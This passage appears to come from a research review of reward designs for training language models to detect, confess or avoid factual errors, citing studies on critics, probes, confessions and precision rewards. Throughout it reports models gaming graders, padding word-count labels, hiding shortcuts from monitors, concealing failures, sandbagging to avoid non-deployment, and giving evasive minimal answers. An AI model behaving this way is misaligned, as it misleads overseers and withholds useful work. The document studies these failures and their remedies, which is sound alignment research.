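When the researchers checked their trained models, first-answer accuracy had not fallen under Self-Disagreement. It averaged 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B over the nine benchmarks. They call this a control rather than a result, because training raised first-answer accuracy under every reward they compared. The more useful comparison is with models trained on the same questions to give a single correct answer, since that training gave no reward for making an error and then correcting it. Those models averaged 54.1% and 37.0%, so rewarding corrections seems to have reduced first-answer accuracy little or not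 at all.

They also checked for copying, since a model could raise its score by adopting whatever answer the challenge proposes. The final answer matched the challenge's 69% of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, and 71% when the reward covered the final answer but the model didn't have to give a ruling. The match rate was only 39% to 42% in the versions that rewarded correct rulings, which were also the best at defending right answers.

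*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* acknowledges that these checks are one-sided, because a model that refuses a challenge it should accept passes all of them. The reward penalizes such refusals separately, but they still became more common. When Qwen3-8B faced arguments from 17 challengers, it kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 53% of the time before training and 89% afterward. When its answer was wrong and the challenge was right, it ended on the right answer 84% of the time before training and 53% afterward. Quadrupling the penalty for these refusals moved both rates a few points back toward their values before training.

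Average accuracy can also hide planted errors on a few questions if the model improves on others. But a model that plants an error can already produce the right answer, so it should often recover even when the challenge is unhelpful. The paper reports that when the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 4.3% of the time after training, compared with 3.5% before. Most of its errors must have been genuine, because it seldom recovered in these cases.

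The choice of training questions may have helped limit planted errors. A model can most easily plant errors on questions it answers reliably, and the researchers removed those by keeping only the 476 of 2,629 questions that the original model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time.

### Grading the repair and leaving the draft alone

In long factual answers, a model could plant errors or say less. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, to repair false claims in its own long answers. Their method, RLFR, relies on *probes*, which are small networks that read a model's internal activations and estimate something about the text it is processing. They trained four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked the claims and repairs with web search. The method works in four steps:

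1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe marks the passages that make a checkable claim. A second estimates the chance that each claim is unsupported, and flags it if that chance is at least 70%.
3. In a separate context, the model is shown a flagged claim and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it. It then writes a short continuation that does so.
4. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions.

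A readable and specific correction earns between 0.1 and 0.95, depending on the probability the probe assigns to the error having been fixed. A retraction earns at most about 0.62. The model earns nothing if it maintains the claim or if its repair is too vague to identify what was wrong. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model under training can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

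This is almost purely a detection reward, but planting errors brings no advantage. The model writes 32 repairs of each flagged claim, and training compares each one only with the other 31. All 32 follow the same draft, so a worse draft doesn't help any of them. If the draft were also rewarded for its repairs, planting errors could increase the reward. A text with ten flagged claims could receive up to 9.5, while a flawless one would receive nothing.

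Prasad and colleagues found that unsupported claims in first drafts fell from about 17.5 per text to 15.8, a reduction of 10%, while the total number of claims barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4. The model had therefore neither planted errors nor stopped making claims. They also had Gemini compare 1,000 pairs of answers on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Since nothing rewarded the draft directly, its improvement must be a side effect of learning to repair errors. *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, attributes the improvement to greater caution about unsupported claims.

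Unsupported claims fell by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on making repairs while the model writes. Better drafts contribute 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting each repair into the text, where the model reads it before continuing, and 13 come from the errors the repairs fix. The 58% figure also depends on writing 32 repairs for each flagged claim and using the one the probes score highest. Goodfire reports that even without training, inserting the original model's own repairs reduced errors in the surrounding text by about 25%.

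Texts with inserted repairs contained fewer claims, 59.1 on average, but unsupported claims fell from 17.5 to about 9.6. The number of claims that were supported, or that Gemini could not settle, rose by about three per text, so the lower total doesn't seem to be the start of a vagueness failure. Prasad and colleagues attribute it to the inserted repairs making the model more careful as it goes on writing.

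The repairs do suffer because right claims receive no reward. The probes wrongly flag about one right claim per text. Before training, the model kept such a claim in roughly 30% to 45% of cases, and afterward it almost never did, because the reward is zero for keeping a claim and up to 0.95 for changing it. The 58% figure already counts these spoiled claims as errors. At one per text, the harm is small compared with the five or more real errors that the probes catch, but a checker with more false alarms would do more harm.

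The evidence comes from one model, and the same Gemini system both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Prasad and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts by hand, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from a reward for detecting its own errors in long factual text without making more errors to repair.

### One model to find errors, another to avoid them

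Another way to remove the incentive is to divide the work between two models, a generator and a critic. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. The generator writes a biography, and the critic names one fact in it that is likely to be wrong. FActScore then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

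The critic is rewarded for finding errors, but only the generator can put them into the biography, and the generator loses when the critic finds one. If a single model received both rewards, they would always add up to 1 and provide no training signal. Wu and colleagues started both models from the same version of Qwen3 and trained them with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. Direct preference optimization makes winning outputs more likely relative to losing ones.

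The generator can still win by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim independently has an 11% chance of being wrong, and the critic always finds an error if there is one. A biography with 27 claims then wins about 4% of the time, one with 13 claims about 22% of the time, and one with no claims every time. Wu and colleagues control length only by asking for four or eight sentences, and a sentence can contain five claims or none.

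They did count the facts, and the results for eight-sentence biographies show how much the generator cut.

| Generator | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Total | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 34.5 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-8B, critic also trained | 24.3 | 3.0 | 27.4 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 31.7 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic also trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 26.4 | 0.817 |
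| Qwen3-4B, critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 0.825 |

When the generator and critic trained together, the total number of facts fell by 17% to 21%, but the number of correct facts rose by about two. The generator was mostly dropping or replacing wrong claims. With a frozen critic, it also produced fewer correct facts than before training. Its factual precision was still slightly higher than with a trained critic, so anyone comparing the two 4B runs on precision alone would have picked the one that lost correct facts.

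This is likely because a frozen critic keeps looking for the same kinds of mistake. The generator can leave out the kinds of claim that the critic tends to challenge, but a critic that is still learning can start challenging other claims. The share of challenged facts that turned out to be correct rose quickly to about 81% with the frozen critic, and only slowly to about 60% with the trained one. Wu and colleagues found something similar in programming, where a critic proposes test cases that a program might fail. With a frozen critic, the generator avoided detection by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

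They also compared their method with FactTune-FS, which doesn't depend on a critic's choices because it checks every fact in a biography. FactTune-FS left Qwen3-8B with slightly more correct facts (25.1) and slightly more incorrect ones (3.8), and it needed nearly six times as many checks. For a designer who cares about detail as well as precision, the choice between the two methods is close.

Training the critic makes it harder for the generator to earn reward by leaving out information, but no critic can find an error in a biography that states no facts. The generator may never have produced such a biography, because a model asked for eight sentences about a person's life rarely leaves facts out of all eight.

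## Hiding contradictions instead of resolving them

A model can also keep a false claim and delete the true one that contradicts it, which is worse than leaving out the false claim. Suppose a model writes in the first paragraph of the Renner biography that she moved to Toronto in 1958, and in the second that she first left Austria in 1962. The second date is correct. On rereading, the model can change 1958 to 1962, keep both years and point out the conflict, or keep both without mentioning it. It can also delete the sentence with 1962, which makes the biography consistent but leaves it wrong.

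*Contradiction suppression* means hiding a contradiction without correcting the error behind it. How a model can do this depends on how the reward counts contradictions. If the reward counts the ones the model reports, the model can leave the contradiction unreported. If a checker reads the biography, the model has to delete one of the two conflicting years.

The table below compares penalizing the model by 1 for each contradiction it reports with penalizing it by 1 for each contradiction a checker finds. The checker reads only the biography and, for now, is assumed to find every contradiction in it. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages.

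| What the model does | Wrong years left | Charge per contradiction the model reports | Charge per contradiction a checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 1958 to 1962 | 0 | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (+1.00) |
| Keeps both years and reports the conflict | 1 | −1 (−1.73) | −1 (−1.00) |
| Keeps both years and doesn't mention it | 1 | 0 (+0.58) | −1 (−1.00) |
| Deletes the sentence with 1962 | 1 | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (+1.00) |

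A penalty based on the contradictions the model reports falls only on honest reporting and treats all other responses the same. A penalty based on the contradictions the checker finds also applies when the model stays silent, though less reliably than the table suggests. If the checker missed 31% of contradictions, as GPT-6 Sol did on ContraDoc, the average penalty for silence would be 0.69. Neither penalty distinguishes deleting a contradiction from correcting it.

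Deleting is also easier than correcting. To correct the draft, the model has to know which year is right, but deleting either sentence removes the contradiction. A model that deletes one at random will keep the wrong year half the time. The reader is then worse off than with the contradictory draft, which at least gave a reason to look the date up. Checking the remaining year against an encyclopedia would catch the error, but that takes a search for each claim, and the model can still avoid the penalty by giving no year.

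Something similar happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty that mistakenly covered a model's written reasoning. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Rewarding the report separately from the answer

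The obvious fix is to stop penalizing the model for reporting its errors and start rewarding it for reporting them honestly. OpenAI researchers published a method of this kind, called *confessions*, in December 2025. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it and adds some later results.

The model first answers a prompt and receives the ordinary reward for its answer. A system message then prompts it to write a confession that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, analyzes whether its answer met each one, and adds any uncertainties or judgment calls. A second model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the answer's reward. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and still keep what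 it gained from the bad behavior.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes training that rewarded accurate confessions whether or not the model had broken its rules. A model that meets every objective and correctly reports this can therefore earn the reward without having an error to confess, so this is not a detection reward in the sense used so far.

Scoring the answer and the confession separately matters because a shared reward would again penalize honest reports. Suppose a model gets 1 point for an answer with a hidden error and 0.5 for honestly confessing the error, but loses the answer's point if it confesses. It then gets 1 point for staying silent and 0.5 for confessing. If it keeps the answer's point either way, it still gets 1 for staying silent but 1.5 for confessing.

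Adding the two scores together, with no cancellation, could instead give the model a reason to plant errors, as rewarding corrections can. Barak and colleagues argue that a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. Suppose the judge credits 95% of true admissions but only 80% of true statements that nothing went wrong. A flawed answer would then earn slightly more confession reward, on average, than a flawless one.

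Separate rewards don't completely isolate the answer from the confession, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess changes the weights it also uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. Its method puts the honest reporting in a small add-on to the network and switches the add-on off while the model writes its answer. Spillover can also help, as when Prasad and colleagues rewarded only repairs and the first drafts improved too.

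Even with the rewards separated, a model might learn to deceive the confession judge, just as it can deceive the grader of its answer. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is "the path of least resistance", though they don't claim that their judge is immune. In their example, a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool the grader is more likely to be rewarded. When it confesses, the model might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it can now tell the truth by showing how it cheated, which is more likely to be rewarded as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

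The argument is persuasive for deliberate cheating, where the model has the evidence available. It is weaker for a slip like Renner's two dates, because the model has to detect the slip before it can confess to it.

### What confessions caught and what they missed

In one experiment, the OpenAI team deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answer and the confession. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted poorly, and during training the model found ways to pass without meeting the requirement, such as labeling a sentence "(12)" when it did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failed answers as training went on. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and the share of failures the model admitted approached 100%.

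This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit one reward and report honestly under another. It is also the clearest case of disclosure without improvement, since the model kept presenting wrong word counts as correct in its answers while admitting them afterward. Barak and colleagues don't report a run with the same word-count reward but without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the honesty came from confession training. The model might have admitted the trick when asked even without that training.

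They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on several tests unlike the training tasks. Each test defined its own bad behavior, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five categories:

- The model named an objective that it had failed because of the bad behavior.
- It mentioned the behavior but didn't connect it with a failed objective.
- It discussed the behavior and was unsure whether it had occurred.
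- It didn't mention the behavior.
- It claimed that the behavior hadn't occurred.

When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because even the untrained model mostly gave the right account. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to name a failed objective and less likely to be unsure. This could reflect more careful checking or greater honesty, and the categories can't distinguish the two. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an independent summary of the original study, reports that in 11 of 12 tests, a version of GPT-5 trained this way confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. These results don't include counts of contradictions or of checkable claims in the answers.

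Confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This is the most important limitation for factual writing, because most contradictions in a biography are presumably unintentional. The model may be no better at finding them in its own text than the checkers that miss them in text written by others.

Results on one test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, also appeared to get worse with training. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the misses were borderline. In these, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay under the threshold.

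A confession's fixed format also means that a model can answer honestly about the objectives it lists and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. Written reasoning has no such format, and in many early tests a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those tests mostly measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, which a confession isn't designed to reveal.

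### Disclosure when nothing rewards it

Most training rewards success at a task and ignores how the model reports failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects a model that already admits its failures. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must use each of four numbers exactly once to reach a target. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by reporting failure. Then they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding the model for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and repeated the run 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the random sampling.

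Feng and colleagues measured *failure disclosure* as the share of a model's failed attempts in which it acknowledged the failure. A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "unable to find" or "no exact". A human reviewer agreed with the program on 80 of 97 examples and found that it had missed some admissions but had not counted any false ones. Each model attempted each of 20 puzzles 24 times. The researchers had picked these puzzles because the starting model failed them and reported it, which might have exaggerated the effect, but disclosure varied just as widely on the other 80 puzzles in their test set.

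The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of attempts and disclosed between 26% and 90% of their failures. Measured by standard deviation, disclosure varied 3.9 times as much as the solve rate, and the two were essentially uncorrelated. The average disclosure rate fell only slightly, from 68% before the reinforcement learning to 63% after it, with ten models above the starting level and ten below. Training on success alone left disclosure largely to chance rather than steadily teaching the models to hide failure. A developer who looked only at solve rates would not have seen the differences in disclosure.

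Models that didn't disclose a failure either submitted a wrong answer without comment or presented it as right. In one example with a target of 10, the model submitted an expression that equals 15. Its written check in the same response contradicted this by reaching 10, and the model presented the answer as verified.

Feng and colleagues attribute the instability to how weakly the training constrains disclosure. Nothing in the reward keeps it at a particular level, so tiny differences early in a run can grow. They trained six models with the same random seed and data, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. Disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave a bit-for-bit identical result all five times. They also resumed training from one half-trained model ten times, changing only the random sampling.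 The resulting models disclosed between 11% and 88% of failures, although this was the widest spread among the eight sets of continuations they ran.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The model learned to write "Thanks for the question" in half of its training examples, chosen regardless of whether the solution was right. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase belonged, the model followed the rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. The instability therefore affects habits that the training doesn't tie to anything, and has little to do with failure as such.

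GRPO somewhat discourages disclosure, though indirectly. An admission of failure normally appears in a failed response, so when other responses in the same group solve the puzzle, the update makes the admission less likely along with the failed attempt. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups where it could occur. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from the penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding reliably made runs more alike, so the penalty probably isn't the main reason runs differ.

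A model that doesn't admit a mistake may have missed it, or may have noticed it and not reported it. To separate noticing from reporting, the researchers stopped failed attempts at the point where an admission could begin. Inserting the blank line that came before admissions in the training examples raised the average admission rate from 71% to 83%. Inserting a message that a checker had found the answer wrong as well did not make the runs more consistent. In this format, a cue to start reporting the failure mattered more than being told about it. The test can't show what the silent models had detected by themselves.

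The remedy they propose, called *anchoring*, brings back a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but only on failed responses in a readable format. It doesn't reward disclosure. The table gives average shares of failed responses, with the range across runs in brackets. Its figures come from a different classifier from the phrase search, so the levels differ somewhat.

| Model | Anchoring | Admits failure | Ends without comment | Claims success |
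|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 69% (37–91) | 14% (0–51) | 18% (9–28) |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 72% (49–83) | 10% (0–32) | 18% (8–28) |
| 7 billion parameters | No | 52% (4–94) | 21% (0–46) | 27% (2–59) |
| 7 billion parameters | Yes | 84% (71–97) | 2% (0–6) | 14% (3–28) |

Anchoring made both models more consistent. It lowered the smaller model's solve rate but raised the larger one's by about seven points. In the larger model, it nearly eliminated silent endings but only halved false claims of success, which are worse for a reader. Anchoring can only preserve what the starting model did, so it doesn't help if that model rarely disclosed anything.

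The experiments used small models on arithmetic and path-finding puzzles, and results did not vary as widely in short trials with a few other model families. The experiments also did not test a penalty for contradictions. Still, they give reason to be cautious about any single training run in which a model seems to have stayed honest.

### Is an honest report enough?

Suppression is arguably still a concern when a model is rewarded for confessing its errors, because that reward makes errors visible without making them rarer. The opposing argument is that visibility is enough, since a person or another program can correct errors the model reports truthfully, and it then matters less what the answer's reward encourages.

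Both are partly right, depending on whether the reader sees the confession. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and confession training raises the number of wrong claims it reports from 12 to 18. Someone who discards every reported claim is left with two errors instead of eight. Someone who sees only the answer still gets 20. Barak and colleagues accept this limit. They describe confessions as a way to report misalignment rather than prevent it, and they want separate work on the answers themselves.

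The objection also assumes that a designer can set the reward so that reports are truthful both when they identify an error and when they say there is none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how narrow the range of workable rewards can be. Their reward concerns errors in programs given to the model, so it isn't a confession reward, which would concern errors in the model's own answers. The model declares a program correct or buggy. A "buggy" verdict earns *r* if it comes with an input on which the program fails. A "correct" verdict earns *b* without any check, even if the program has a bug.

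If a bug report succeeds with probability *p* and a successful report gets reward *r*, the average reward for reporting a bug is *pr*. The reward for keeping quiet with an unchecked "correct" is *b*, so *pr*/*b* should have to exceed 1 for the model to stay honest. One of the coding models started with a success rate of 0.735, and at that rate *r* has to be more than about 1.36 times *b*. Honesty did not collapse in any run with *pr*/*b* above 1. It also survived in some runs slightly below 1, because the model became better at finding bugs in time.

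Raising the reward further does not make the model more honest, and it can teach the model to report bugs that aren't there. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, so a reader could no longer rely on their bug reports.

Confessions avoid this in principle by also rewarding an accurate statement that nothing went wrong. But the judge often can't verify that statement, just as no set of tests can prove a program correct. If the judge accepts "no errors" by default, the model earns an unchecked reward, like *b*, for reporting nothing. If the judge requires proof, the model has a reason to find fault with correct answers.

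A reward for disclosing failures may not work if a developer adds it after other training has made the model stop reporting them. In programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could increase or restore failure reports while the model still produced some, but could not bring them back once they had disappeared from its samples. GRPO compares responses sampled for the same prompt, so it can only reinforce admissions if at least one of those responses contains one.

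Developers may also be tempted to use the confessions to train the errors away. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions could then lose their effectiveness, because the training selects for models that conceal bad behavior as well as for models that don't behave badly. Lowering the answer's reward for each confessed error again penalizes the model for each contradiction it reports, so an honest report gets the lowest reward.

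The safer combination keeps the confession's score out of the answer's reward and penalizes the answer for errors that a separate checker finds by comparing it with evidence. The penalty applies whether or not the model reports the error, so the model gains nothing by not reporting it. Deleting 1962 and keeping 1958 no longer helps either, because 1958 contradicts the encyclopedia. The model can still avoid the penalty, however, by deleting both years.

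## Making fewer claims when precision is rewarded

When a model deletes both of Renner's years, it removes any date error the checker could catch, but it also leaves the reader without a date. Dropping claims in this way is the best-documented form of the vagueness failure, partly because researchers can easily measure it by counting the checkable claims in a model's answers before and after training.

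These experiments reward factual precision or answers without errors. None of them rewards a model for flagging its own mistakes, so their rewards are closer to avoidance rewards than to detection rewards. They still share the feature that produced vagueness in the earlier calculation, in that an extra correct claim adds little or nothing to the reward, while an extra wrong one lowers it.

### When one more claim pays

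When the reward is factual precision, a response with *T* checkable claims, *F* of which are supported by the evidence, scores *F*/*T*. A biography with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8, and one that states a single safe fact scores 1.0.

A common variant adds 1 to the denominator, making the reward *F*/(*T* + 1). The single fact now scores 1/2, or 0.50, and the longer biography scores 8/11, or 0.73, so the order reverses.

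To see when the model should add a claim under this variant, suppose the new claim has probability *p* of being right. The response will then have *T* + 1 claims, of which *F* + *p* are supported on average, and its expected reward is (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2). That is higher than *F*/(*T* + 1) when

(*F* + *p*)(*T* + 1) > *F*(*T* + 2)

which simplifies to *p* > *F*/(*T* + 1). The cutoff is simply the response's current score. With eight claims out of ten supported, a new claim has to be more than 73% likely to be right. Under the plain ratio the same steps give a cutoff of *F*/*T*, here 80%.

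Suppose the model could make twelve claims about Renner. Four are 95% likely to be right, four are 80% likely and four are 60% likely.

| Claims included | Right on average | Expected *F*/*T* | Expected *F*/(*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the surest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| The four surest | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| The eight surest | 7.0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| All twelve | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The plain ratio gives the model no reason to make more than one claim, while the smoothed ratio gives it reason to make up to eight. Neither makes the last four claims worth including, although each of those claims is more likely to be right than wrong.

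The cutoff also rises as the rest of the response improves. A claim with a 75% chance of being right is worth adding to a response that scores 0.70 but not to one that scores 0.78, so the cutoff is higher for a more accurate model.

The added 1 has the same effect as counting one extra wrong claim in every response, and that effect shrinks as the response makes more claims. This creates a small hidden bonus for saying more, but the bonus falls off quickly. At a precision of 80%, going from one claim to ten raises the score from 0.40 to 0.73, but going from ten to twenty raises it only to 0.76.

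Experiments with such rewards have had mixed results. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the number of supported claims rose, though some of the facts were less relevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that detail fell in a smaller rerun of a method that uses the smoothed ratio.

### All or nothing

Other designers give a reward of 1 if every claim in a response is right and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a response with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with 20 claims earns it 36% of the time. Each new claim multiplies the chance of earning the reward by its own chance of being right, so even a safe claim can't raise the expected reward, and a response with no claims scores best.

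A model reached that extreme in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on competition problems. The only reward came from a checker that looks for wrong steps and scores each step of a solution. The lowest step score became the reward for the whole solution, so one bad step was enough to lower it. Within 100 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy had fallen to 0%. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong step for the checker to find.

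With a second checker, which estimates whether a solution is on course to succeed, the same model wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. The collapse into an empty sentence therefore seems to come from how the first checker scores, not from the model or the problems.

### Shorter answers to factual questions

In factual writing the collapse is usually partial, because developers add something to limit it. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with an all-or-nothing reward. Some training questions came with a long web document, and every claim in the answer had to follow from it. For others, the model answered from memory and only the checker saw the sources. They instructed the checker, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, to count a claim as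 unsupported unless it found a passage that clearly supported it.

A fully supported answer earned 1 and any other answer 0. To preserve detail, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from a bare answer and 0.1 from one with a little extra information. They also subtracted 0.2 for garbled text. The penalty for missing detail is too small to outweigh the risk that a long answer includes an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a bare answer of five claims earns 0.57 on average after the penalty, and a rich answer of 20 claims earns 0.36.

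The results fit this arithmetic. On FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, the share of MiMo's answers without an unsupported claim rose from 35% to 79%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 47% to 79% and the average fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On two tests without a document, the number of claims fell by between a third and a half. These figures are for the version the researchers preferred, in which the checker also read a summary of the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe this behavior as reward hacking, an evasive strategy of giving answers too brief or uninformative to contain errors.

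Part of the drop in claims comes from refusals. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the biography questions in FActScore. Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct, so refusals could account for most of the rise in fully correct biographies, from 5% to 44%. They don't account for the whole fall in claims, from 16.6 to 8.0 per question, because even if the refusals contained no claims, the biographies that the model did write averaged only about 11.

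On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of false answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to rise only after the rate of false answers had leveled off. Models learn to withhold answers faster than they learn to get more right, so a model rewarded for either will tend to withhold answers first.

Wang and colleagues then tried two other ways to bring the detail back.

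The first was a win rate. A judge model compared each new answer with one from the model before training, and the new answer earned a point if the judge rated it more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. The win rate did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the old answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept choosing the short, accurate new ones, which would mean it rewarded the brevity it was meant to prevent.

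The second was a claim-count ratio, the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the old model's answer, capped at 1. It did make answers longer again late in training, but it also produced the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three long-form tests. This is unsurprising, because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. An answer with one error has already lost the main reward, so adding claims can only raise the ratio. A model that is likely to make an error therefore does best by making as many claims as the old model did, whether or not they are true.

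Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether an application needs accuracy or detail more. Their experiment doesn't quite show that accuracy and detail must conflict, since neither remedy distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones.

### Checking what the shorter answers leave out

A count of claims can't show whether the missing ones mattered. Several of the same researchers addressed this in a later comparison, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They had two frontier models list, for each question, the points that a good answer must cover and others that it might. A third model merged the lists. They then trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 under five rewards, changing nothing else.

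The table shows results on FACTS Grounding for two of those rewards, averaged over two judge models. "Support only" is the all-or-nothing reward. The combined reward gives 50% of its weight to full support, 40% to coverage of the checklist and 10% to beating the untrained model's answer. Coverage runs from 0 to 1, and optional points count only once an answer has covered all the required ones.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
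|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, combined | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 |
| Llama 8B, before training | 37% | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| Llama 8B, support only | 76% | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| Llama 8B, combined | 77% | 0.70 | 13.7 |

Under the support-only reward, both models cut more than half of their factual sentences, and coverage fell by nearly a third. The cuts removed information the questions had asked for as well as padding. For the Llama model, this loss had no benefit over the combined reward, which gave as many fully supported answers with far better coverage. For Qwen3-4B there was a trade-off, because the combined reward lost a good part of the gain in support.

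The averages over all four of the study's tests look similar but need more careful interpretation. The average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to about 9 for the Llama model. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33, but about 70% of that drop comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage on those biographies collapsed under every reward, including one that rewarded coverage alone, so the support-only reward can't be the main reason for the drop.

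These figures also come from runs with a safeguard against very short answers. In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for any answer too short to judge. This limited how far the number of claims could fall.

### Counting only contradictions as errors

How much an all-or-nothing reward discourages claims depends on what the checker treats as an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrow definition for its binary retrieval-augmented reward. A response earns 0 if the checker finds a clear contradiction between it and passages from the web, and 1 otherwise. A wrong date, name, number or cause counts as a contradiction, but an omission or a claim that the passages never mention does not. The checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response at once alongside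 eight passages from pages the researchers had collected in advance.

In the Renner biography, the model would lose its reward for giving the wrong year for the move to Toronto, but the three patents would not reduce the reward, whether they were real or invented.

Penalizing only contradicted claims makes a long answer much less risky. At the 2.8% rate of contradicted claims that Song and colleagues found, a checker using this rule would pass a 20-claim answer 57% of the time. A checker that also penalized inconclusive claims would almost never pass one, so the model would have little to learn from. However, the narrower rule leaves false claims unpunished when they are too obscure for the checker to contradict.

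Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B this way. For the larger model, the share of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a reduction of 39.3%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (The paper's abstract describes these two results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those are percentage points. In relative terms the reductions are 62% and 43%.)

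On short questions, the improvement came mainly from the model declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. After training, the model said it on 55% of the PopQA questions and 28% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers required an answer, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't forgotten anything measurable.

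Long answers became much shorter. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). Answers to everyday requests in AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares two responses, also became shorter, and they won about as often as before (59.4% and 59.3%).

So this reward more than halved the number of claims, and the reader lost almost nothing. The narrow definition of an error probably helped, but so did early stopping and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers ended a run if performance fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval, so part of the preserved quality comes from choosing when to stop. In a separate comparison, the model exploited the reward in the obvious way, by giving brief, uninformative answers, when the weight of the drift penalty was 0.001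 but not when it was 0.003.

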